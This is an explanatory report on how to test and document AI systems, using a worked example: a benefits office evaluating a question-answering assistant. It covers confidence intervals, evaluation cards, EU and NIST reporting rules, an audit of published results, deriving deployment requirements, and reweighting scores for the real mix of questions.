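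Rare errors are hard to rule out with a small test. If the office had found no dangerous answers among its 400, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.75%, or about one in 130. The card should therefore give the number of answers checked along with any claim that there were no serious errors.

### Human baselines

A score of 91% may be better or worse than what staff achieve. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends statistically robust human baselines for tests that compare AI with an alternative. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks evaluators to describe any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, it asks them to explain why and give another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models.

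Many benchmark reports omit the human baseline or the conditions under which it was measured. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text, and only 49 gave a human baseline. Only one stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Without such details, a reader can't tell whether a model outscored people because it was better at the task or because the people had too little time and a poor screen.

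An overall average can also hide opposite patterns in human and model accuracy. On the original questions in Humanity's First Exam, people were least accurate in mathematics and most accurate in vision, while the models showed the reverse pattern. Testers should report human results for the same subgroups as the system's results.

### Cost and failed runs

The card should include the cost of each answer, because a supplier may be able to raise a score by spending more on reasoning. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Neon used an average of 9,852 reasoning tokens per answer at its highest effort and 787 at low effort, and its reliability was almost the same. A buyer who sees only the high-effort result might pay for twelve times as much reasoning as the task needs. Rabanser and colleagues found that an agent's costs can vary widely between runs of the same task, so the range is useful as well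 as the average.

Failed runs include refusals, crashes and answers cut short at a length limit. They matter most when the score requires many successes in a row. Claude Opus 5.5 refused only 1.6% of the time in Humanity's First Exam, but those refusals lowered its score for complete families from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures because the questions were harmless.

### The results part of the office's card

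| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Overall | 364 of 400 correct, 91%; standard error 1.4 points; 95% interval 88% to 94% |
| What the interval covers | Generalized accuracy, for similar questions by the same caseworkers; assumes independent questions, though many share a guidance page |
| Subgroups | Routine: 288 of 300, 96% (93% to 98%). Complex: 76 of 100, 76% (67% to 83%). Wilson intervals |
| Kinds of error | 16 left out something the claimant needed; 8 gave a wrong amount or form; 9 gave a wrong deadline or wrongly told the claimant not to apply; 3 gave no answer |
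| Serious errors | The 9 about deadlines or applying: 2.3% of answers (1.2% to 4.2%); 7 were on complex questions |
| Consistency | Not measured; each question asked once |
| Human baseline | None; caseworkers who had not seen the questions were unavailable |
| Cost | 10p per answer; 67 hours of marking |
| Failed runs | The 3 blocked questions listed in the protocol part; none repeated |

The nine serious errors could cost claimants money. Seven of them were in the assistant's answers to the 100 complex questions, a rate of 7%, compared with less than 1% for the routine questions. A caseworker who reviewed only the answers to complex questions could have caught most of the serious errors.

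Consistency is the cheapest of the missing results to measure. Staff could choose 60 questions at random, including some of each kind, and ask each one five times, in a new conversation each time. At 10p an answer, the 300 answers would cost £30, plus the time to mark them. The results would give a first indication of whether the assistant keeps failing the same questions or could fail almost any of them.

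## What rules require and what evaluators publish

The benefits office could fill in its card because its own staff ran the test. Buyers who rely on other people's tests have only what developers and independent evaluators publish. Several official documents describe what evaluators should record, but most are voluntary, and a large audit in 2026 found that published results usually lack basic details.

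### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", its term for a small number of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026.

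The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. A European Commission page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that provides a model with systemic risk must obey the Act even if it has not signed, but it has to show compliance in some other way.

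Appendix 3 of the safety chapter asks signatories for evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour". The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) divides this into three qualities:

- Internal validity: the results are as accurate as possible within the test and free of flaws in method. Evidence might include large enough samples, statistical tests, repeated runs under different conditions and close reading of logs.
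- External validity: the results are a suitable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Evidence might include a description of the test environment and how it differs from real conditions.
- Reproducibility: other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Evidence might include peer review or an independent repeat of the test.

The glossary lets the developer choose what evidence to provide. Its examples for external validity are all forms of documentation, so a developer could describe how a test differs from real use without measuring how much the difference matters. For reproducibility, a developer can share its data and code securely with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. A signatory can therefore satisfy this part of the Code without publishing anything. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model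 evaluations* (2025) gives more concrete advice on all three qualities, both for benchmarks and for studies of how much a model improves people's performance.

Signatories must also carry out thorough elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that elicitation methods must match the skills of people who might misuse the model. Signatories must normally also engage qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access, for example to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that a developer may go without outside evaluators if it can't find any after reasonable efforts, or if its model is at least as safe as one that already counts as safe.

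A developer can use the exception for similar models only if it foresees no materially different risk scenario and knows of no change that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the older one on a set of light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. This gives developers a reason to want low scores and to test half-heartedly. The elicitation rules should limit that temptation, but no outside evaluator has to check the scores.

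The Act has separate binding rules for high-risk systems, such as those public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that Article 10 covers assumptions about what data measure, which is close to construct validity. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Even once they apply, the rules might not cover an assistant that only answers questions about benefits.

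### Voluntary standards

NIST AI 300-1, the July 2026 draft by Amironesei and Dunietz on public documentation of datasets and models, includes a base template for models with eight main fields. Only the field that identifies the model is required, so evaluation is optional.

The draft also contains a stricter "default profile", a version of the template with more detailed fields. It changes evaluation and its methods, test datasets and results from optional to recommended. Third-party evaluation, robustness and measures of reliability such as confidence intervals remain optional. Because none of these fields is required, a company could conform to the default profile without publishing any test results. The default profile for datasets is stricter. If a dataset has a defined purpose, the provider must describe how it checked that the data suits that purpose.

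The template also lets anyone write a new profile that makes an optional field compulsory, so a group of public bodies could agree to require test results with confidence intervals. A provider that includes test results in its document must put them, or a reference to them, in the evaluation field, where buyers can easily find them.

NIST asked for comments on the draft by 16 September 2026. Any international standard that grows out of it would be voluntary too.

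STREAM, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, is narrower and calls for much more detail. In the reports they publish with new models, developers who follow it explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. The standard was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and it includes a three-page template. The detail is worth the effort because a developer may cite a low score on such a test as a reason to release a model.

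| Document | Who it applies to | Is it binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Yes | Model evaluation, among other duties |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Providers that sign it | No, but following it shows compliance with the Act | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility; usually outside evaluators |
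| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers of those systems | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Testing, data quality, accuracy, robustness and information for users |
| NIST AI 300-1 (draft) | Any organisation that adopts it | No | Evaluation optional in the base template, recommended in the default profile |
| STREAM | Developers that report chemical and biological tests | No | Purpose, method, results and effect on decisions |

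None of these currently requires the supplier of a benefits assistant to show customers how it tested the product, so the office has to ask for that in the contract.

### How the Evaluation Cards website builds a record

The EvalEval Coalition starts from results that people have already published. It chose the contents of its records after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing 12 people who run or use evaluations. Software fills in most of each record from three sources:

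- Every Eval Ever supplies the test results. Besides the shared format, it has a public repository and converters that translate the output of common testing programs. Other results come from leaderboards or directly from contributors.
- Auto-BenchmarkCard, the software by Hofmann and colleagues, supplies descriptions of the benchmarks.
- Public catalogues of models supply facts such as the release date, the size and whether the weights are available.

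A contributor to Every Eval Ever must name the model, the dataset, the testing program and the organisation that reported the score, and state whether that organisation developed the model. The format also has optional fields for temperature, maximum answer length and a confidence interval.

The software then has to work out which records describe the same thing. A model may appear as "gpt-4" in one source, "gpt-4-0613" in another and "OpenAI GPT-4" in a third. The software looks for an exact match in a table of known names, then ignores capitals and punctuation, then removes any ending that is on a short list of common ones. If it still finds no match, it keeps the original name and marks it for a person to review. The coalition checked a sample of 200 names of each type and found that the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. Accuracy on new data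 may be lower, because the developers refined the matching rules on the same collection.

Each score also gets a path with up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For example, the path for a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" consists of the MATH family, the composite index published by the company Artificial Analysis, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced-mathematics split, and accuracy. Readers can then avoid comparing the score with one on different questions from the same family. The software separates averages from their components. It split one GPT-4o record into an average of 0.634 and five benchmark scores, including 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and it leaves the average out of site-wide rankings.

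### The four signals

The website shows four signals about each record. The benefits office's card would get these results:

| Signal | What the software checks | The office's card |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Temperature and maximum answer length; for agents, also the testing program, plan and limits | Flagged: temperature recorded, maximum length missing |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields have an entry, mostly about the benchmark | Construct, source and metric filled in; licence and similar benchmarks blank |
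| Provenance | Who reported the score, whether anyone else did, and which risks relate to the benchmark | Independent of the developer; one reporter |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% of the scale | Nothing to compare, since nobody else has run the test |

The completeness score is the average over the 28 fields. An entry counts as 1, a blank as 0 and a partly completed field as a fraction:

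completeness = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) / 28

The software raises a comparability flag when:

(highest score − lowest score) / (top of scale − bottom of scale) > 0.05

It makes this comparison between different set-ups used by one reporter, and also between different reporters.

The office's card gets a reproducibility flag because it omits the maximum answer length, even though staff recorded the model version, system prompt, documents, filters and time limit. A supplier that advertised "91%, temperature 0, maximum 4,096 tokens" would get no flag, although nobody could repeat its test without the questions.

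### What the audit found

The coalition applied the signals to its whole collection, which by 4 June 2026 held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

| Finding | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks at least one basic reproducibility field | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 48,698 (96.5%) |
| Median completeness of documentation | 635 benchmarks | 10.7% |
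| Only one party reported a score | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | 98.2% |
| Scores differ by more than the 5% threshold | 181 metric groups with several reporters | 94 (51.9%) |

Maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and temperature from 93.9%. For agent tests, the plan and limits fields were always empty. The coalition also looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an independent tester had reported results. The independent testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' contained none.

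Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Buyers of agents therefore have less independent evidence, even though agents' scores depend on more settings.

### How far the figures hold up

A field in the collection may be blank even though someone published the information. The coalition argues that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources, but this is true only if its converters capture everything in those sources. Dhar and colleagues found that some details appear only in cited papers or on benchmark websites, which a converter might not cover. A figure of exactly zero for developers suggests that the software copied scores from announcements or tables and missed settings given elsewhere. Some reasoning models also do not let testers set a temperature,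 so there may be no value to record.

The reproducibility check is too lenient in other ways. It does not require the random seed or the hardware, and it requires the testing program only for tests that involve agents. The experiments with inference engines showed that two testers can use the same settings and still get very different scores. The 96.5% is good evidence that readers seldom find the settings next to the score, but weaker evidence of how many results someone could reproduce.

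The median completeness score of 10.7% mostly reflects how many benchmark cards the coalition has made so far. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatic benchmark card, and most of the 28 fields come from those cards. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% on completeness and the rest scored 11%. Three fields out of 28 is 10.7%, so the median is probably the score of a typical benchmark without a card. If the coalition made cards for the remaining 424, the median would rise sharply even if benchmark developers published nothing new.

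The 98.2% figure accurately describes the collection, but it gives a poor idea of the evidence on well-known models. The collection includes thousands of models, and few people have a reason to retest an obscure one. GPT-5, by contrast, had 213 results from 19 organisations. On MMLU-Pro, 166 of 401 models (41.4%) had scores from at least two organisations. Matching errors could also hide some second reports, because if the software lists one benchmark under two names, it looks like two benchmarks with one reporter each.

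Several organisations had reported scores for about 900 pairs of model and benchmark, and the coalition found a difference above the threshold in only 7.2% of them. Among the 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric, the rate was 51.9%. The rates probably differ because the organisations had no metric in common for most of the 900 pairs, so their scores could not be compared. The larger figure is the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a small and unrepresentative sample.

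The count also seems to depend on the method. For MMLU-Pro, the coalition's paper reports six models with a large difference between organisations, but its screenshot of the website shows 82 out of 172.

Some differences may come from the matching software. The paper's example for MMLU-Pro is "Llama 3.2", with 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from another tester, Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the example does not specify one, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

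The 5% threshold also doesn't account for sampling error. Two extra right answers on a 30-question test could easily happen by chance, but they raise the score by 6.7 points, which is enough for a flag. A three-point gap on a test with 12,000 questions would get no flag, even though it would be far too large to be chance. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also tends to grow as more organisations report, even if they all test the same way. Standard errors would solve much of this problem, but contributors don't have to supply them.

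### The cost of records and the risk of box-ticking

Amironesei and Dunietz accept that documentation takes staff time and can delay a release. A longer document is also harder to read and to keep up to date. They expect staff to recover some of the time later, because those who need the information again will know where it is. They also report that industry groups in particular favour a common format, which would reduce work for both writers and readers.

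The EvalEval Coalition thinks earlier formats did not catch on mainly because they took too much work. Developers had to fill in forms by hand and often repeated what they had already written in a model card. Automatic extraction removes most of that work. The coalition's software can rebuild the whole collection in under 20 minutes on a modest server.

Extraction works well for facts that a testing program already stores, such as its version, the temperature and the maximum answer length. It can't recover decisions that nobody published, such as which prompts the testers discarded or why they dropped some questions. These decisions often determine whether a score is trustworthy. The coalition deliberately leaves them out and relies on links to other records, including preregistered plans. The field for such a link was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Testing programs could export their settings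 by default, and the staff time saved would be better spent writing down these decisions.

Records that are easy to complete may also encourage box-ticking. The EvalEval Coalition warns that developers may present a complete record as proof of a good test, so it gives no grades or pass marks. But each model's page has a "documented" badge with a percentage, such as 36% for 14 of 39 results, and companies are likely to treat this as a grade. The coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* gives a checklist for raising the percentage and promises that this turns "marketing numbers into claims that hold up". That promise is too strong, because publishing the settings lets other people check a claim, which may then turn out to be wrong.

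The same guide describes a missing detail as a claim that the developer deliberately did not make. The EvalEval Coalition's paper is fairer, because it acknowledges that the information may not have been captured. Developers who did publish their settings can ask for a correction, since the coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* invites anyone to report a wrong or missing number with a source. The site keeps a dated history of changes.

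There is little evidence so far that the website improves decisions. One interviewee who works on policy preferred it to other ways of reviewing results, and another said it saved a lot of time. But the coalition recruited its interviewees through its own contacts and has not yet run a systematic study of users.

Collecting records in one place is most useful where scores conflict. On MMLU-Pro, the website shows scores of 76.40 and 11.96 for the same model, QwQ-32B. A gap that large almost certainly comes from the set-up, the scoring or a data error. A buyer who saw only one of the scores would have no reason to question it.

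The main weakness in the benefits office's test is that caseworkers wrote the questions, and none of the four signals would detect it. A reader could find this in the data part of the card but would have to know why it matters. Mukundan and colleagues propose a record organised around the claim an institution relies on. The institution would state the claim, give the evidence and its limits, and say what it will do if the evidence fails. The office's card has 42 entries, but none of them covers how accurate the assistant needs to be.

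## Turning a deployment requirement into a test

The benefits office tested its assistant before deciding how well it needed to perform. Starting from the intended use and working back to the test is safer, because people who set a requirement after seeing a score can easily choose one that the score meets. In a 2025 outline for a standard on AI testing, NIST recommends that an organisation set objectives, turn them into requirements and only then pick test methods. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, begins with what people outside AI development expect of a system in the setting where they will use it. Each stage produces a document that the next stage uses, so an auditor can trace a test back to the need behind it.

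The office can follow five steps:

1. Name the decision, the users and the conditions of use.
2. List the harm that each kind of error could do.
3. State a measurable requirement, with a threshold and a confidence level.
4. Choose constructs and metrics that fit the requirement.
5. Match the requirement to the available evidence, and mark every part that no test covers.

Measure 2.3 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from 2023, calls on organisations to demonstrate a system's performance in conditions similar to those in which they will deploy it. This clause depends on the first step, because NIST does not define "similar" and nobody can judge similarity without a written description of the deployment. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists a revision of the framework among the agency's tasks. The revision's stated aim is to remove references to subjects such as misinformation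 and diversity, so this clause will probably survive.

### The decision, the users and the conditions

The objective on the office's card is to inform the decision whether to buy the assistant. That is too vague, because the office could use the assistant in very different ways. Caseworkers could check its drafts before sending them, or claimants could read its answers on a public website. An error rate that is tolerable in the first case may be unacceptable in the second. The office wants to use it on the public website, with nobody checking the answers.

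In automated driving, a system's *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions under which it is meant to work. These can include the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. For example, a company might design a driverless taxi to drive only on the streets of one city, at up to 45 miles an hour, and not in snow.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a claim about a system's performance is incomplete unless it states the domain. For example, "This taxi has fewer crashes than human drivers" needs to specify where and in what conditions, because a good record on dry city streets is no evidence about icy rural roads.

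California's reports on automated cars can mislead readers who ignore the domain. Companies that tested cars on public roads had to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when automated driving stopped and a person took over. Each company chose its own vehicles, routes and conditions, so a low disengagement rate could come from a better system or from easier roads. The state does not intend the reports to be used to compare companies, but readers can easily use them that way.

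A count of failures is also hard to interpret without the number of opportunities to fail. Lin and colleagues point out that US federal crash reports do not adjust for how far each company's cars drove. They consider a study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo's taxis stronger evidence because it compared crashes per mile with human benchmarks. Its conclusions still apply only to the conditions that the benchmarks matched.

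Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" for comparisons between deployed systems. Before using operational data, evaluators would write down the ability of interest, the outcome measured, the opportunities for failure, the domain, how the data arose and what the system is being compared with. They argue from one industry's experience and have not tested whether such contracts improve decisions. A contract would at least have made the gap in the California data obvious.

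The office writes this domain for its assistant:

- Users: adults with no training in benefits rules, asking for themselves or a relative.
- Questions: typed in English, in the user's own words, about any benefit the office pays.
- Setting: the public web page, at any hour, with follow-up questions allowed and no caseworker involved.
- Exclusions: questions about appeals or individual records.

A taxi company can keep its cars inside their domain by refusing trips beyond the city limits. The office has less control because claimants can type anything, so it also needs a requirement for questions the assistant should not answer.

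A narrow domain makes a requirement easier to meet. If the office limited the domain to well-formed questions that the guidance covers, its existing test would fit almost perfectly, but many claimants' questions would fall outside the domain.

### The harm from each kind of error

A single accuracy figure treats all errors alike. Staff list the kinds of error they found in the test, and add one that they did not find but think possible:

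| Error | Likely harm | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline, or wrongly told not to apply | Lost payments | Often not; the claimant may never apply |
| Wrong amount or form | Delay, or a budget built on the wrong sum | Usually, when staff process the claim |
| Something important left out | Delay or a second enquiry | Usually, when staff process the claim |
| No answer | A phone call | Yes, at once |
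| Wrongly told to apply | Wasted time for the claimant and staff | Yes, when staff reject the claim |

The first and last rows show opposite mistakes about the same question. An assistant that told everyone in doubt to apply would waste some time, but very few people would miss a payment because of it. An assistant that made the opposite mistake equally often would be just as accurate but do much more harm.

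Caseworkers should draw up this list with claimants, because a caseworker may regard a two-week delay as minor even when it would be serious for a claimant with rent due in a few days. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a review process that includes interviews with a system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the communities it affects. They cite research showing that existing tools for responsible AI often treat users as an afterthought. They tried the process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. This is early evidence that the process is usable and finds problems, but not that it leads to better outcomes.

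### A threshold and a confidence level

The office must also be able to test the requirement. "The assistant must be accurate and helpful" is too vague to test. "No claimant may ever lose a payment because of the assistant" is clear, but the office would have to follow every claimant to check it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells testers to look for both problems. A requirement should be testable in principle, and someone must be able to build a workable programme of tests for it.

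The office settles on three limits for questions within its domain:

- At least 90% of answers to claimants' own questions must be right.
- At most 1% of answers may contain an error that could cost someone a payment.
- Among complex questions, at most 2% of answers may contain such an error.

The third limit protects people with complicated circumstances, because a good average could otherwise hide errors in their cases. The whole 95% interval must satisfy each limit.

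Testing can't show whether these limits are right. Staff could compare them with how often caseworkers make the same mistakes, but they don't have that data yet. They can calculate how many errors the limits would allow. If the office received 20,000 questions a year, an error rate of 1% would produce 200 answers that could cost someone a payment.

The 91% score does not meet the first limit even on the test's own mix of questions, because its interval runs from 88% to 94%. The assistant would have needed 372 right answers out of 400, or 93%, for the whole interval to be at or above 90%. Longer tests leave more room for error:

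| Questions in the test | Right answers needed | Costly errors allowed under the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 372 (93.0%) | 0 |
| 1,000 | 919 (91.9%) | 3 |
| 2,000 | 1,827 (91.4%) | 11 |

These figures use the Wilson interval and assume the questions are independent. A product that scored exactly 91% would need a test of about 3,460 questions to pass.

A strict rule protects claimants but can also reject a good product. With 400 questions, an assistant with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would pass only about 2% of the time. An assistant with a true accuracy of 92% would meet the requirement but still fail the test about three times in four. With 2,000 questions, the 92% assistant would pass about 87% of the time. If the office can't run a longer test, it could accept a lower confidence level, but it should decide that before the test and record the reason.

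The mix of questions could make as much difference as sampling error. The assistant scored 96% on routine questions and 76% on complex ones. If those rates held for claimants' questions, overall accuracy would fall below 90% once more than 30% of the questions were complex. In the test, 25% were complex, and nobody at the office has counted the share among claimants' questions.

### Matching the requirement to the evidence

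All three limits concern the content of answers to questions that the assistant should be able to answer. The domain and the list of harms suggest three further constructs: recognising a question that it can't answer, giving answers of consistent quality, and leaving claimants clear about what to do. *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a self-assessment from the US defence department's AI office, includes a useful check at this stage on whether the metrics are relevant to both the task and the setting. Accuracy is relevant to the task, but in this setting a correct answer doesn't help a worried claimant who misreads it.

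The office adds a limit for each of these constructs and compares all six with its card:

| Requirement | What the 91% score shows | Other evidence on the card |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% right on claimants' own questions | 91% (88% to 94%), but on caseworkers' questions | None |
| At most 1% of answers with an error that could cost a payment | Nothing | 2.3% (1.2% to 4.2%), on caseworkers' questions |
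| At most 2% of answers to complex questions with such an error | Nothing | 7% (3% to 14%), on caseworkers' questions |
| Referral to a caseworker for at least 95% of questions that the guidance does not cover | Nothing | None |
| At least 85% of questions answered correctly on all five of five tries | Nothing | None |
| At least 90% of claimants know what to do next after reading an answer | Nothing | None |

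The 91% score partly fills one of the six rows and leaves the other five empty. The last three rows have no evidence of any kind because nobody has tested them, so a supplier who quoted only the 91% would not be hiding bad results there.

The other results on the card are bad. Both rates of costly errors, and their entire intervals, are above their limits. The overall rate depends on the mix of questions, and would fall to about 1% if only one real question in 20 were complex. The rate for complex questions does not depend on the mix, and claimants' versions are unlikely to be easier than the caseworkers' questions, which were tidy and complete. So although the test is too easy to show that the product is good enough, it can still show that it is not.

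### Developmental and operational testing

Most of the gaps in the table come from the kind of test that the office ran. The US armed forces have long separated two kinds, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes for the Department of the Air Force (DAF):

- *Developmental testing* checks whether a system meets its technical specifications and the terms of the contract. It takes place throughout development and covers components as well as the whole system.
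- *Operational testing* measures whether a system can accomplish its mission when representative personnel use it in the planned environment. Conditions should be as close as possible to those expected in combat.

An aircraft radio could meet every specification on the bench and still fail an operational test because pilots wearing gloves cannot turn the dial. Developmental and operational testing of aircraft have traditionally been separate phases. A system that failed developmental testing went back to its engineers, and one that passed moved on to operational testing. If it failed there, it returned to the developmental phase.

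The National Academies committee concluded that this strict sequence fails for AI. A model in use will certainly meet conditions that its training data did not represent. Developers then retrain it, and testers have to check the new version under both the old and new conditions. The committee therefore wants testing to continue throughout a system's life, including after it enters service.

The Department of Defense takes a similar view in its 2025 guidebook. It considers comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in the input. Systems also change quickly during development. These problems make it harder for testers to generalize from particular tests to the decisions officials have to make. The department's main remedies are to involve testers from the start of development and to supplement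 physical tests with formal methods, which check a system's properties mathematically. It also wants developmental tests to examine how people work with the system, including whether their trust in it matches its performance.

The guidebook is of limited use for an assistant built on a language model, because the department leaves problems specific to testing generative AI to later editions. It is also written for government test teams on programmes far larger than the office's. But the distinction between the two kinds of testing is still useful, because an organisation needs evidence of both even when blending the phases changes when each test takes place.

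The office's test was mainly developmental. Staff checked the product's answers against a written rule, using questions they had written themselves. The test's one operational feature was that staff used the same web page that claimants will use. But no claimant wrote a question or had to act on an answer.

### The four stages of TEVV-Athlon

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to plan the missing tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and the name echoes "decathlon" because a system goes through several events. NIST published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. An organisation uses the framework to build its own assessment, in which "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks" related to what it wants to measure. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*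 (Marks, 2026) names the framework's four stages.

In the **articulate and organize** step, the organisation sets out its objectives and organises the evaluation around them. The office has done most of this by writing down its decision, domain, harms and limits.

**Define and construct.** The organisation decides what to measure and how. The office could plan four events:

| Event | Questions | Result needed |
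|---|---|---|
| Claimants' own questions | 1,000 past enquiries, drawn at random | At least 919 right; at most 3 costly errors |
| Questions outside the guidance | 200, written by staff from other offices | At least 197 referred to a caseworker |
| Repeated questions | 60 of the past enquiries, five times each | At least 57 right on all five tries |
| Claimants using the assistant | Their own, in a field trial | At least 90% know what to do next |

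For the first event, staff would replace names and other personal details with invented ones, but leave the wording, spelling mistakes and omissions unchanged. This addresses the privacy concern that led the office to write its own questions. A random draw would also show the real share of complex questions. If a quarter of the 1,000 were complex, one costly error among those 250 would be enough to miss the 2% limit, so staff might want to draw more complex questions and report them separately.

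Past enquiries are still an approximation, because people may write differently to a chatbot than to an office. Only the field trial could show how a claimant would respond to an unclear answer.

**Apply and measure.** Staff run the events and record each on its own evaluation card. At the earlier rates, the 1,000 answers would cost £100, and marking them would take nearly 170 hours. Staff could use the existing marking rule and software that saves each conversation. The internal auditor should receive the plan, including the results needed, before staff ask the first question.

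In the "synthesize and interrogate" step, the organisation interprets the results and uses them to make its decision. Marks, a risk consultant, suggests asking what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what it did not test. A buyer can ask a supplier the same questions about the supplier's tests.

Marks reports that NIST's draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the office paid its supplier a bonus for every point above 90% on a fixed set of questions, the supplier would have a reason to tune the assistant to those questions. NIST therefore recommends several complementary methods, including real-world testing. The office could also draw new enquiries for each test.

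NIST does not prescribe a standard list of tests for the framework, so an organisation that wants a particular answer could choose events that are likely to produce it. Marks worries about the opposite problem, that auditors and managers will turn the framework into one more checklist. Writing the limits before choosing the events offers some protection against both, because it shows which events serve no purpose, since they match no limit, and which limits remain untested.

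If the assistant meets its limits on routine questions but not on complex ones, the office could still use it for only the routine ones and send the rest to caseworkers. Claimants can't be expected to know which kind they are asking, so software would have to sort the questions. The test would then have to include that software, and the office would need a new limit on how often it sends a complex question to the assistant.

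## When a test score supports a claim about deployment

The benefits office's assistant scored 91% on caseworkers' questions, and the office requires at least 90% on claimants' questions. Whether the score is evidence that it meets the requirement depends on how the two sets of questions differ. Staff can use simple arithmetic to correct for one difference, the mix of routine and complex questions.

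### Reweighting the score

Suppose the questions in actual use fall into several kinds. Let wₖ be the share of questions that are of kind k, and aₖ the system's accuracy on that kind in the test. If accuracy on each kind is the same in use as in the test, then:

accuracy in use = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … = Σ wₖaₖ

A quarter of the office's test questions were complex, and 0.75 × 96% + 0.25 × 76% gives the familiar 91%. If half of claimants' questions are complex, the same accuracies average to 86%. The standard error of the new figure is √(Σ wₖ²aₖ(1 − aₖ)/nₖ), where nₖ is the number of test questions of kind k. Here it is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 82% to 90%. The formula also works for other rates, such as the share of answers with an error that could cost someone a payment:

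| Complex questions in use | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval | Costly errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 92% to 96% | 1.3% |
| 25% (as in the test) | 91% | 88% to 94% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 90% | 87% to 93% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 86% | 82% to 90% | 3.8% |

The estimate stays at 90% or more as long as complex questions make up no more than 30% of the total. But the whole interval has to meet the limit, which requires a share of at most about 18%.

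The interval widens down the table because the test had few complex questions. If staff had written 300 complex questions and 100 routine ones, and found the same accuracies, the interval for an even mix would have been about 83% to 89%.

### Where the formula fails

Wrong shares are the easiest fault to repair, because staff can estimate the shares without running the assistant. If they drew 200 past enquiries at random and found 60 complex ones, the share would be 30%, give or take about 6 points. That uncertainty changes the estimated accuracy by only 1.3 points either way, since the two accuracies are 20 points apart. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that built its benchmarks from requests to its own language model, grouped by kind. The requests were in Russian and came from one company, so other organisations can copy the method but should count their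 own shares.

Leaving some kinds of question out of the test is a bigger problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a system fails only on inputs that are almost absent from the test but make up nearly all of its actual use. Such a system can get a perfect score and still fail nearly all the time. Without an assumption that links the test to actual use, a perfect score puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

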